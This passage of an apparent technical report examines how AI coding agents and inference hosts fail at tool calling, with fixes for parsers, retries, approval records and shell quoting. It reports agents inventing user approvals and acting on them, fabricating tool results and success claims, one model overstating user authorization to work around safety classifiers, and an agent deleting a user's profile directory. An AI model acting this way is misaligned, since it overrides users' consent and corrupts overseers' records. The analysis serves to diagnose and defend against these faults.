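| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
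| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but Groq often made them on different requests than the official service did. Six of the 14 outside deployments had schema scores between 71% and 76%, as one would expect if they all lacked a component like the Enforcer, although Moonshot AI doesn't say that they did. The newer K2 Thinking model did better on vLLM, where 87.22% of its calls satisfied the schema.

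In April 2026 Moonshot released a broader set of tests with its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many reports of poor benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, but that differences between hosts were widespread even apart from these errors. The new tests check the settings first, then cover images, long outputs and coding as well as tool calls. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

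These comparisons show that a service has a problem without showing whether the model or the software around it caused the failure. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) separates the two for Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for serving models. Its "Dynamo errors" include parser faults and timeouts. The other column covers model behaviour, plus a few cases that need further inspection. Each cell gives the result for release 1.2 followed by the result for the development version on June 5, 2026:

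| Model | Failed probes | Dynamo errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 of 36 → 2 of 36 | 21 → 0 | 1 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 → 0 of 46 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 → 3 of 48 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 8 of 46 → 4 of 46 | 2 → 2 | 6 → 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 → 2 of 46 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 of 48 → 0 of 46 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14 of 48 → 14 of 48 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 12 |

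Across the seven models, Dynamo errors fell from 32 to 9, while other errors fell only from 19 to 16. Most of the improvement came from Kimi K2.6. Its calls had been going into the reasoning text instead of `tool_calls`, so a buyer who saw only its 22 failures would have blamed the wrong component. Parser work didn't help GPT-OSS 120B. Most of its failures came from the model, which, for example, often made one call when the request needed several. The probes are deliberately awkward cases, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary traffic fails.

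The most worrying remaining fault occurs when an argument contains text resembling a control token. With Gemma 4, Dynamo returned a structured call whose SQL string stopped just before that text. The parser had apparently read part of the data as syntax, but the call still looked complete. The missing part could be the condition that limits the query to one account, as in the truncated `DELETE` command.

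An engineer needs the model's raw output to tell a model fault from a parser fault. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls* recommends repeating the failing request with `"logprobs": true`, which makes the server return each generated token with its exact bytes. The joined bytes show what the model wrote before the parser changed it. This method recovers only the answer channel for models that write in several channels, including gpt-oss and Kimi K2, so it can miss a call that ended up in the reasoning.

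### Invented tools and wrong arguments

Some calls have perfect syntax but name a tool that doesn't exist. This seems uncommon when the right tool is available. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) found that most models rarely called functions outside the list they had received. The risk is greater when the right tool is missing, or when the history mentions a tool that is no longer available, as in the Kimi case. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses two tests that an auditor can copy. In both, the model gets a question that requires a tool. It has no tools in the first test and only an unrelated one in the second, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

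*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking every tool name and argument against the tool registry before the permission check. Permission checks typically cover only known tools, so one that uses a list of forbidden tools, for example, would allow an invented `wipe_disk`. The registry check also catches invented arguments, such as an `override` flag on a money transfer. The harness should never replace an invented name with the closest real one, because a call to `preview_cancel_exports` may be an attempt at a harmless preview, and `cancel_exports` would cancel the jobs.

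How often tool calls omit required parameters depends heavily on the model. On the hardest tasks in *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), MiniMax-M2 left them out 13.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.3 times for Claude Opus 4.6. A schema check catches all of these omissions.

Wrong values are harder to catch, and they are common. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested regularly produced wrong values and wrong types. In a case described in *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), someone asked a factory assistant about defects at the bonding station. The model invented the identifier BOND-1, the database found no rows, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled test with 72 calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. The tool could have prevented the false report about the bonding station by returning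 "unknown station" instead of an empty list, which is also the result for a real station with no defects.

*StateMirror* (2026) defines hallucinated calls more broadly, to cover wrong assumptions about the agent's environment. It found at least one such call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding-agent runs. They occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, so an agent can often recover from them.

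### Blocking invalid tokens during generation

Schema-constrained generation prevents syntax errors while the model is writing. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets out the general algorithm, which repeats these steps for every token:

1. The model assigns a probability *p*ⱼ to each token *t*ⱼ in its vocabulary.
2. A separate program, the completion engine, checks whether the text so far would still be valid if *t*ⱼ came next. It sets *m*ⱼ to 1 if so and to 0 if not. The full list of ones and zeros is the mask.
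3. The software sets the probability of every token with *m*ⱼ = 0 to zero and rescales the rest, so that each token's new probability is *m*ⱼ*p*ⱼ / Σₖ *m*ₖ*p*ₖ.
4. It picks the next token from the new probabilities.

Suppose the planner has written `{"account_id": `, the schema requires an integer, and, for simplicity, each account number is one token. The model gives a 50% probability to a quotation mark, 30% to 4812, the correct account, and 20% to 4821, a wrong one. The mask removes the quotation mark, and rescaling raises 4812 to 60% and 4821 to 40%. The output now has the right type, but the wrong account is still two-thirds as likely as the correct one.

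Tool calls complicate this because the rules change partway through a reply. The model may write ordinary text before it chooses a tool, and that choice determines which schema applies. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) handles this by detecting the tags that open a tool call. The engine leaves text unrestricted until a tag appears, then applies that tool's grammar until the call ends. It also supports Harmony's channels. A mask for Harmony headers would prevent the stray channel marker that eous wanted to remove afterwards.

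Masking can improve results. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B programming problems and a tool named `run_tests`. On 22 of 100 problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write. With strict schema enforcement, it never made this mistake, and it solved 61 problems instead of 44.

### When the mask causes the failure

A mask that enforces an output format can also block tool calls. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated a production agent that stopped using its tools when its developers required the final answer to follow a JSON schema. The serving software applied the schema to everything the model wrote, so the tokens that open a tool call had zero probability. The model returned neatly formatted answers without looking anything up. Their remedy is to let the model call tools without the schema and apply it only to the final answer.

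The current Harmony parser in vLLM applies a response schema only to the final answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. But it also disallows the commentary channel, where gpt-oss normally writes its tool calls. Anyone who combines tools with a response schema should therefore test that the model still makes tool calls.

*tool_choice*, a report by paolovic on GLM-5.2's Hugging Face page, describes another case, in which the server failed altogether. The model was running on vLLM 0.24.0 with thinking disabled and a tool call required. The request "Say hello" returned a server error with one tool, and hung indefinitely with four tools and no length limit. The logs show that the grammar rejected tokens the model had produced, and paolovic suspects that one of them is a reasoning marker. That doesn't fully explain the fault, because a working mask should have kept the model from producing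 those tokens. Letting the model decide whether to call a tool avoided the problem, as did naming a specific tool. A time limit and a token limit on every request would at least have ended the hang.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that even a mask that works correctly guarantees only that completed output is well formed, not that the output will be completed. A call can still be cut off at the length limit, so masking doesn't make automatic repair safe.

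A mask can also force the model to invent a value. If `account_id` is required and the request doesn't mention an account, the model has to write a number anyway. The schema should allow a value such as `"unknown"`, which the harness turns into a question for the user. When only a few values are valid, such as the stations in a factory, the schema can list them all. The model then couldn't write BOND-1, although it could still pick the wrong station.

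### When to retry, reject or repair

When a call fails a check, the harness can choose its response by working through these steps in order:

1. **If the tool may already have run, don't send the call again.** Find out what happened first.
2. **Repair the call only if it is complete and has one possible reading.** bbrowning applies a similar standard and accepts repairs "without ambiguity or loss". The repaired call must still pass every normal check.
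3. **Otherwise, ask the model to try again**, with a specific error message and a small fixed limit on attempts. Remove the faulty call from the history first if the model tends to copy it, as Kimi K2 did with its IDs.
4. **If the attempts run out, reject the call and report the task as failed.** The raw text must not become the final answer.

Applied to the faults described above, the rule gives these results:

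| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Stray channel marker after the full name of a declared tool | Repair |
| Call ID without its usual prefix | Repair, if the rest names a declared tool |
| Call cut off at the length limit | Retry with a higher limit |
| Undeclared tool, or an argument outside the schema | Retry with the list of valid names |
| Required value that the request doesn't contain | Ask the user |
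| Raw call in the final answer | Retry, and never run the text as a command |
| Timeout after the tool received the call | Check the result before doing anything else |
| The same fault on every attempt | Reject, and inspect the template and parser |

Retries work best against random errors. They would not have helped with Kimi K2's missing marker, because vLLM would have built the same faulty prompt each time.

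## Stopping an agent from obeying user messages it wrote itself

A tool call can have correct syntax and valid arguments and still carry out a request that no user made. In 2026, users of several coding agents found the agents writing the user's next message and then acting on it.

### Reports from January to May 2026

Dwyer first noticed the fault on January 27. After Claude Code had told itself to deploy the uncorrected draft, Dwyer asked whether it had just done that. It replied, "Ha, no that was your message!", then fixed the five errors and deployed again. The conversation history was still in the model's input, so having the full exchange available didn't correct the misattribution.

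In the other session, Dwyer had asked for cheap flights. The agent couldn't finish the search, asked whether to run it again for the missing routes, and answered itself with "That's enough, thanks!" Still writing as Dwyer, it praised an $875 fare from Amsterdam to Johannesburg and promised to look up the remaining routes by hand. This time the false message made the agent stop working, which a permission check can't prevent because there is no action to block.

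In April, Dwyer collected more cases. A Reddit user reported that Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an order to shut down a machine with an expensive data-centre chip, and then attributed the order to the user. A reader called nathell shared a transcript in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as approval.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post from the same month on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that monitored training runs in an unattended loop. Between checks, an agent would write itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then act on it. Some of these messages told the agent to change how it monitored the run, and it did. The post reports this behavior in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

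A commenter on that post had encountered the problem with Opus 4.6 at the end of March. Claude Code had asked whether to commit some work and update CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. A notice then appeared that a background agent had finished an experiment. The line "Yes, please commit" came directly after the notice, along with an instruction to write a new default setting into CLAUDE.md. The user interrupted after Claude Code had read one file, and wrote "I didn't type that". Claude Code agreed that the text had only appeared to come from the user. It said it would disregard the text and had changed nothing.

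A challenge may not be enough to correct the agent. This user had included the right answer in the challenge, while Dwyer had only asked a question, and an unattended agent has nobody to challenge it.

### How Cursor's prompt tags came back as input

The best-explained case comes from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of Claude Opus 4.7 describes a session from May 27. After the agent offered options A, B and C, a message appeared that read "I choose B" in Chinese, with the word "Human:", a date and time, and the tags that Cursor puts around a real user's query. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent responded as if they had. Other messages the user hadn't sent read "[Stop]" and "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off."

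Cursor's staff confirmed that two bugs had combined:

1. The client, the part of Cursor that runs on the user's computer, wrongly decided that a finished reply had broken off. It added the message telling the model to continue.
2. The model produced another turn, and in such turns it sometimes repeated labels and tags from its own prompt.
3. Cursor hadn't escaped those tags, so the copies could look like a real user message.
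4. The false "continue" messages kept coming, and each new turn used up part of the user's quota.

The "continue" message is an ordinary software bug, since the client wrote it and no model was involved. The repeated tags are accidental injection. They are the clearest known case of leaked system text acting as input, because the vendor confirmed the diagnosis and the copied text includes formatting that only the harness should write. The staff didn't explain why the model invented a choice. One plausible reason is that it had nothing left to continue. After a question with three options, the most likely next text is the user's answer, and the user's earlier messages had all come with those tags.

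Other threads show that the client's bug didn't depend on the model. In *Cursor automatically injects "Your previous response was interrupted" after every response*, a user found that it occurred with every available model, even after the reply to "Hi". In *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, staff said it happened more often in long sessions and advised starting a new chat, because the fault persisted within a conversation.

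Cursor later told the May user that the false "continue" messages had become much less common. It was still tracking the fake "Human:" blocks.

### What raw logs would show

It remains unclear whether the harness mislabelled the model's text in Dwyer's sessions or the model mistook its own text for the user's. Dwyer at first suspected mislabelling because the model was so certain that the user had written the text. Readers noticed that the fault tended to appear as a conversation approached the limit of the model's context window, the most text it can process at once.

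An engineer could separate these explanations by comparing the model's raw output with the next request that the harness sends:

| Explanation | Raw output | Next request |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabels the model's text | Contains the message, as reasoning or as part of a reply | Has the message under a user marker |
| The model misreads its own text | Contains the message, perhaps after "Human:" | Has the message under an assistant marker, as it should |
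| The model opens a new user turn and the server fails to stop it | Contains the control tokens for a user turn, then the message | Depends on how the parser divides the output |
| The client adds a message | Doesn't contain the message | Has the message under a user marker |

The log has to include token IDs, because a control token and ordinary text that spells the same marker can look identical on screen. Screenshots and exported transcripts aren't enough, because the harness has already assigned each line to a speaker.

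Long context could make any of these faults more likely, so it isn't an alternative explanation. Long sessions also contain more turns, and so more chances for an error. An auditor should therefore compare the error rate per turn in short and long sessions, or replay the same final turns with the older history removed.

For Claude Code, the public evidence suggests that the model was at fault. In the late-March transcript, the false "Yes, please commit" has the same bullet as the agent's real replies, while the words the user typed have a different mark, so the display at least identified the right speaker. The "Human:" prefix also suggests that the model wrote a whole user turn, because a harness that mislabelled reasoning wouldn't be expected to add it. We can't tell from either clue what the next request contained. In April, Willison singled out a harness bug that kept deleting the model's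 older reasoning, but it can't explain Dwyer's sessions because Anthropic introduced it on March 26.

The harness may still have contributed to the error. According to a prompt in *source dump of claude code*, a copy of the program's leaked source, results from worker agents arrive as user-role messages that look like the user's own. If the late-March notice arrived that way, the model had asked a question and then received a user turn with no answer in it. Anthropic had evidently foreseen a related problem, because it also used the prompt to tell the model never to invent the workers' results.

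Some commenters on LessWrong suspected that training might reward agents for inventing permission. An agent that invents permission to skip a failing test no longer has to choose between obeying the user and getting a good score. The flight search fits this idea, since the invented reply excused the agent from unfinished work. The new default setting in CLAUDE.md is a weaker fit because it doesn't obviously make anything easier. A few anecdotes aren't enough to test the idea, but an auditor with many cases could count how often the invented message favours the easier course.

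### What Anthropic has disclosed

In July 2026, Anthropic changed the notices that Claude Code adds when a background task finishes. They now include a statement that no human input has occurred, to prevent Claude Code from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This is the nearest thing to a public diagnosis, because Anthropic treats invented approvals as a real problem and connects them with background notices, as in the late-March case. But the fix relies on the model reading the statement correctly, and the model may misread or ignore it.

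Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, are less specific. Mashable's *anthropic claude opus 4 7 has a 92 honesty rate fewer hallucinations* (2026) quotes the card for Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic claims moderate improvements in "rates of hallucinated input". In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. Hallucinated input presumably includes invented files and tool results too, so these statements don't show how much invented user messages have declined.

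The September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. An overstated approval is harder to spot than an invented one, because the user did approve something.

An agent that acts without asking may be following its system prompt rather than inventing the user's consent. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco quotes a paragraph that Claude Code reproduced from its own system prompt. According to that paragraph, the user isn't watching and questions such as "Shall I…?" will block the work. If an agent with this prompt commits a file without being asked, the auditor should check the prompt first.

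### How a model identifies the speaker

The study of role confusion by Ye and colleagues makes it more believable that a model could mistake its own correctly labelled text for the user's. They trained their marker-detecting classifiers, which they call role probes, on 1,250 sequences of web text for each model, with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens. None of it was chat data. For a token *t*, the probe reads the model's internal state *h*ₜ and estimates, for example:

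Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

This is the probability that the model represents the token as the user's text. A similar score measures how strongly the model represents a token as its own reasoning.

In the gardening conversation, the probes gave the model's reasoning nearly the same reasoning score whether its markers were correct, missing or wrong. They still distinguished reasoning from other text when the markers were correct, with the user's messages averaging only 3% on that score and the final replies 5%. Even when user markers surrounded everything, the Userness of the reasoning was only 2%.

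The larger test, which moved users' messages into tool markers, used 200 real conversations and gave these results:

| Model | Userness under user markers | Userness under tool markers | Score as tool text under tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

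The wrong marker lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points.

Stating who the speaker is also had a strong effect. Ye and colleagues wrapped one command in 212 templates, 24% of which said that the text came from the user. All of the top 5% by Userness were in this group. "Human:" at the start of an invented message likewise labels the text as the user's.

An attack that imitated a model's private reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers reworded it to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

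In these accidents, the model's confidence that the user wrote a message isn't evidence of a labelling bug. Claude could have insisted "that was your message" even if every marker was correct. Removing "Human:" from the text might not help much, because the remaining words would still sound like a user.

This evidence is indirect. The researchers tested no Claude model, and their main test of user-style text moved it into tool results, whereas an agent's invented message appears in its own turn. The results make it plausible that Claude Code mistakes its own text for a user's message, but they don't establish that this happened in any of the reported cases.

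Text was also steadily less likely to register as system text the later it appeared in the input, and adding system markers made no difference. If Claude behaves similarly, a late notice that no human has spoken, as in Anthropic's fix, may carry less authority than a developer expects, even under a system marker, though its wording can still help.

### Invented results after cancelled tool calls

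Agents can also make up a tool's output. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a guide by an independent developer who sells a handbook on such failures, collects GitHub issues that Claude Code users filed. When one of several parallel tool calls fails, Claude Code may cancel the others, which then return nothing or a cancellation notice. Opus 4.8 then sometimes makes up the missing output, such as a plausible command result or a report that the work is done.

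The title of issue 63538 describes a model that "fabricates tool output (and even a user instruction)" after a partly cancelled batch. Issue 63884 describes a model that starts reporting results before its parallel tasks finish. By June 3, these issues had 15 and 11 reactions from other users, which suggests that the fault occurred on more than one machine, but the counts don't show how often it happened. Some users found that the problem went away when they returned to Opus 4.7.

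Suppose the support system's planner sends two calls together, one to count the stuck exports and one to cancel them. The count fails, so the harness skips the second call. The planner reports that it canceled the exports anyway, the grading model outputs PASS, and the script closes the ticket. The invented result is an accidental injection because the script used it as authorization to close the ticket.

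A person can act on an invented result too. therealjhuber recounts in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up* that Claude reported a prompt injection in some tool output and asked how to proceed. The user chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real. Claude searched both output files, found no match and admitted that it had invented the attack. The search is better evidence of this than the admission, because the admission is also model output.

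The fault also occurs outside Claude Code. *Antigravity bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, describes an agent that announced complete success in testing a component that had never existed in the code.

A harness can reduce the risk by returning an explicit result for every tool call. Chen (2026), in *fix*, made this change to Crush, another coding agent. When a user cancelled a tool call, Crush used to leave the call in the history without a result, and model providers rejected the next request. The patch adds an error message as the missing result. Chen wrote it to stop those rejections, but it also removes a gap that the model might fill itself.

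Explicit errors don't fully solve the problem, since some of the Claude Code failures followed a clear cancellation notice. Any component that depends on whether a tool ran should read the harness's execution log instead of the model's output. After a cancellation, the agent should check the outcome with a new tool call, such as reading the file it was supposed to write. Developers can also keep unreliable commands out of large parallel batches.

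### Escape tags in content

The harness should neutralize its own tags in any text it inserts into a prompt. For control tokens, many tokenizers have a setting that encodes a marker's spelling as ordinary characters. For plain-text tags like Cursor's, the harness can replace `<` with `&lt;`, but it should do this only for its own tag names. If it changed every angle bracket, an agent editing a web page might write the altered characters back into the file.

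Developers may escape web pages and tool results but forget to escape the model's earlier replies. Those replies need escaping too, because a model can copy any tag it has seen. Using a random tag name for each session keeps outsiders from guessing the tag, but it offers little protection against the model's own copying, because the model sees the tag around every real user message.

Escaping keeps a copied tag from passing as a real one. It wouldn't have affected Dwyer's "Please deploy", which relied on its wording alone.

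### Stop generation at role markers

The server should end the model's turn as soon as the model starts to write a user message. If the user marker is a control token, it should be in the list of stop tokens. If the marker is plain text, the harness can watch for "Human:" at the start of a line, or for its own query tags. The harness should log the text from the marker onwards, leave it out of the next prompt and wait for real input. It must not treat the shortened reply as an interrupted one and ask the model to continue, or it will recreate Cursor's loop.

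"Human:" also appears in legitimate text, such as an interview transcript or a test file for a chatbot. The check should therefore cover the agent's replies but not the files it writes through a tool.

This would probably have stopped the messages in the monitoring loops. The harness could have discarded the invented instruction and started the next check on schedule. But "Yes, please commit" and "That's enough, thanks!" contain no marker to stop at. To handle these, the harness can require the agent to ask questions through a dedicated tool, then end the turn and run nothing until a person answers. It should also hold background notices while a question is open, since the late-March approval appeared just after such a notice.

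### Record user turns outside the text

When a person submits a message, the harness should save the exact text, the account, the time and a message ID in a record that the agent can't change. It should give a message the user role only if the message is in this record, never because of tags in the text. In the support system, the planner might ask whether to delete the old export files, then write the user's reply itself: "Yes, delete them." The record would contain no user message after the question, even if the transcript seemed to show one.

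In the same July release, Anthropic guarded against a related risk by adding a rule that blocks tampering with session transcripts. The rule applies in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier makes many permission decisions.

Labels inside the text are a poor substitute because the model can imitate them. TechNewsWorld describes a system whose history contained markers for completed tool runs. After seeing these markers repeatedly, the model began to write them itself without running any tools. Once the false markers entered the compressed history, they were indistinguishable from real ones.

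The record must also separate what a person typed from other text sent under the user role. Newer versions of Claude Code send some messages under a system role within the conversation, according to Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*. vLLM rejected these requests because it accepted only user and assistant messages within the conversation. Anyone who converts such messages for a server with fewer roles should make sure that the system's text isn't labeled as the user's.

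According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), text that a "mod" attaches to a prompt has stayed in the user's turn since November 4, instead of being sent as a system message. Mods are extensions, and Claude can write them. A mod written by Claude could therefore add words to a message that a person sent, so the record should store what the person typed separately.

### Accept approval only as an event from the interface

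A record of messages shows that a person typed "yes", but not which action they meant. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) defines a fact as "action-critical" if changing it would change the correct decision to allow an action, block it or ask the user. "The user approved this deletion" is one such fact. The action lacks support if the agent treats the fact as true when it is false, missing or based only on untrusted content.

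For a deletion in the support system, the approval could work like this:

1. The planner requests the deletion. The harness holds the call and stores its exact arguments under an ID.
2. The interface shows the support worker the call itself, rather than the planner's description of it.
3. The worker presses a button. The interface sends the ID and the worker's identity straight to the harness, without passing through a model.
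4. The harness confirms that the call still matches the stored version, runs it once and marks the approval as used.

If the planner writes "the user has approved this", nothing happens, because no program looks for approval in the text. Tying the approval to exact arguments also guards against overstated authorization, so permission to delete one file can't be used to delete the whole directory.

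The approval event also needs protection from other programs, such as hooks, which run automatically at set points in the agent's work. Anthropic says that since November 9, hooks in its Cowork cloud sessions can no longer replace a person's answer to the agent's question. Anthropic also added an option to block an action when a hook fails instead of letting the action run, which is the right setting for any hook that checks permission.

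Identity checks can also apply to the start of a run. Anthropic's *fix* (2026) made its GitHub Action, which runs Claude on code repositories, check in agent mode that a human account had started the run. This broke the automated code reviews of a Linux kernel testing project, which had unknowingly relied on the check being absent. The project restored the reviews by listing the bots it allowed.

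When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to approve its actions. Its owner can approve a narrow set of actions in advance and have the harness queue the rest for later review. An approval classifier could decide instead, but it is also a model that reads text and can misjudge it.

Approval events also can't catch a change of plan that needs no approval, such as ending the flight search early or checking a training run less often. For monitoring, the owner can put the schedule and the alert thresholds in a configuration file that the agent can read but not edit. An invented "Human:" message could still change what the agent writes, but the harness would keep running the checks on time.

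## Checking commands, paths and names before they run

A person can approve a command and still get a different effect, because the program that runs the command applies its own grammar to the text. Suppose an agent finds that an export script fails at a line containing the shell command `set`. It files a bug report with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program:

``gh issue create --title "Export script fails" --body "It stops at the `set` line."``

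Someone who glances at this sees a sentence with a technical term in it. Bash, a widely used Unix shell, does the following:

1. It treats everything between the double quotes after `--body` as one argument. Double quotes keep the words together, but they don't switch off backticks or dollar signs.
2. It runs `set` and inserts the output into the text. With no arguments, `set` prints all the shell's variables, including any passwords and access keys stored there.
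3. It starts `gh` and passes it the finished text, which `gh` posts.

`gh` never receives the backticks, so it can't detect the mistake, and it reports success.

This appears to have happened to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in March 2026. Coinlive, relaying a report from the security firm GoPlus, describes a GitHub issue in which Bash ran the command `set` that the agent had put in backticks. The issue exposed more than 100 lines of environment variables, including Telegram keys and authentication tokens. Penchan, in *An AI Agent can work for you*, retells what seems to be the same event and stresses that no hacker was involved. The incident is thinly documented, but anyone can reproduce the mechanism by putting the harmless command `date` in the backticks.

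One safe version puts the report in a file. The agent writes `issue.md` with the harness's file-writing tool, then runs:

`gh issue create --title "Export script fails" --body-file issue.md`

The other safe version leaves out the shell. The harness starts `gh` directly and gives it a list of arguments:

``["gh", "issue", "create", "--title", "Export script fails", "--body", "It stops at the `set` line."]``

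No shell reads this list, so the backticks are ordinary characters. The file version is safe only if the file-writing tool also avoids the shell. If an agent creates the file with `echo "..." > issue.md`, the same fault occurs earlier, when the file is written. Single quotes around the report would also make the backticks ordinary characters, but the first apostrophe in the text would end the quotation.

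### Text in a variable

A similar fault broke an automated workflow at Continue, a maker of AI coding tools. The workflow pasted an agent's output into a script before the script ran. When the output contained the file name `LogsTabContent.tsx` in backticks, the shell treated the name as a command. The workflow's JavaScript also failed, because JavaScript uses backticks to mark the start and end of some strings. In January 2026 a developer working with Anthropic's Claude Code fixed both faults by passing the output in environment variables.

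The fix works because Bash doesn't look for commands in the contents of a variable it has just expanded. In `gh issue edit 42 --body "$ISSUE_BODY"`, Bash replaces `$ISSUE_BODY` with its contents and passes them to `gh` unchanged. re-cinq's *secure cli patterns*, a guide to passing text to command-line programs, wrongly warns that this line will execute any command inside the variable. That can happen only if another program pastes the text into the line before Bash reads it, as Continue's workflow did, or if a second shell reads the line afterwards. An auditor should therefore search the harness for code that builds commands by joining strings.

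### When a second shell reads the command

Commands for remote machines and containers often pass through two shells. In `ssh host "..."`, the local shell interprets the quoted text first and the remote shell then interprets the result, so a command that is correct for one shell can break in the other.

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage on 56 small tasks. One task asks for a file containing a backslash, `date` in backticks and both kinds of quotation mark. The obvious `echo` command fails because the shell runs `date` and ends the string at the wrong quotation mark. A checker compares the final files, or other results, with what the task asked for, so any command that produces the right result passes.

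Li and colleagues ran each model's command directly, then pasted the same command, unescaped, into `bash -c "..."` and ran it again. The model's text was identical in both runs, so the extra shell caused any difference. They also asked for new commands after telling the models about the wrapper, and ran those both ways. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed:

| Model | Not told, no wrapper | Not told, wrapper | Told, wrapper | Told, no wrapper |
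|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 91.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
| Opus 5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 80.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4 | 28.6 | 58.9 | 67.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 80.4 |

Only 123 of the 415 commands that worked directly still worked when run through the wrapper. Success rates fell by 28.6 to 57.1 percentage points even on the 14 control tasks, which contain no awkward text, because models use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands too. A real `ssh` connection reduced success rates by almost exactly the same amounts. The tasks focus on quoting by design, so these figures don't show how often real commands fail.

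Telling the model about the wrapper is a poor fix. It helped six of the eight models, but their adapted commands then failed more often without the wrapper. The adaptation also depends on the type of quotation mark. When the prompt described a single-quoted wrapper, GPT-5.6-sol passed 53 of 56 tasks with that wrapper and 10 with a double-quoted one. A harness update that changed the wrapper but not the prompt would break commands that used to work.

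In all 448 cases, escaping the command when the harness inserted it restored the result the command gave when run directly. Running the command from a temporary script did the same. Neither method corrects the model's own mistakes, so commands that failed when run directly still failed.

Two common safeguards miss much of this damage. ShellCheck, a program that looks for errors in shell scripts, flagged only 34.6% of the commands that failed because of the wrapper. Each command was well formed by itself and broke only when the harness pasted it into another one. Programs also return exit codes to report success or failure, but between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed runs, depending on the test condition, returned the code for success. Checking whether an agent wrote or deleted files correctly therefore requires inspecting the files themselves.

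JSON can cause the same problem. Inserting a command into JSON by simple string joining caused a drop of 51.8 to 66.1 percentage points, while using a proper JSON serializer caused no drop.

### How six agent systems run commands

Li and colleagues also inspected the code of six public agent systems, each at a fixed version:

| System | What the harness does with the model's output |
|---|---|
| Codex | Passes the command string to a new shell |
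| SWE-agent | Sends it to a Bash session that stays open |
| LangChain | Writes it to a shell's input |
| Terminal-Bench | Types it into an interactive shell |
| OpenHands | Splits it into arguments and starts the program without a shell |
| AutoGen | Saves generated code to a temporary file and runs the file |

A shell may still interpret a command sent through a structured tool call. Codex and LangChain receive the command in a named field, then pass the field's contents to a shell. AutoGen's temporary file avoids an extra layer of quoting, but if the file is a shell script, the shell will still run any text inside backticks.

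The quickest way to learn what a harness does to text is to send a test string through the whole path and compare the result with the original. The string should include backticks around `date`, a dollar sign, both kinds of quotation mark, a backslash and a line break. If anything changes, some component is interpreting the text.

Passing arguments separately does not prevent two faults. First, a file name that begins with a dash can be mistaken for an option, so the harness should put `--` before file names, which tells most Unix programs that no more options follow. Second, the model can supply the wrong text. In a small trial, Li and colleagues had models write typed operations instead of shell commands, and 11 of 36 programs still failed, most often because the model copied the marks around the requested text into the text itself.

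### Three deletions in August and September 2026

In the best-known accidents of 2026, agents deleted the wrong files, and correct quoting would not have prevented this. All three accounts come from the developers who lost the data.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a Windows user who asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. The agent was using a Unix-style shell, in which `/c/Users/` means the same folder as `C:\Users\`. It apparently mistook the Unix-style path for a temporary backup in the wrong place. It then ran `rm -rf` on the user's real profile. This command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

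The agent tried to remove a misplaced copy, but the shell resolved the path to the original. The command was therefore malformed, even though its syntax was valid. The agent wrote "Sorry, typo", but the path contained no typing error. The evidence is a single Reddit post.

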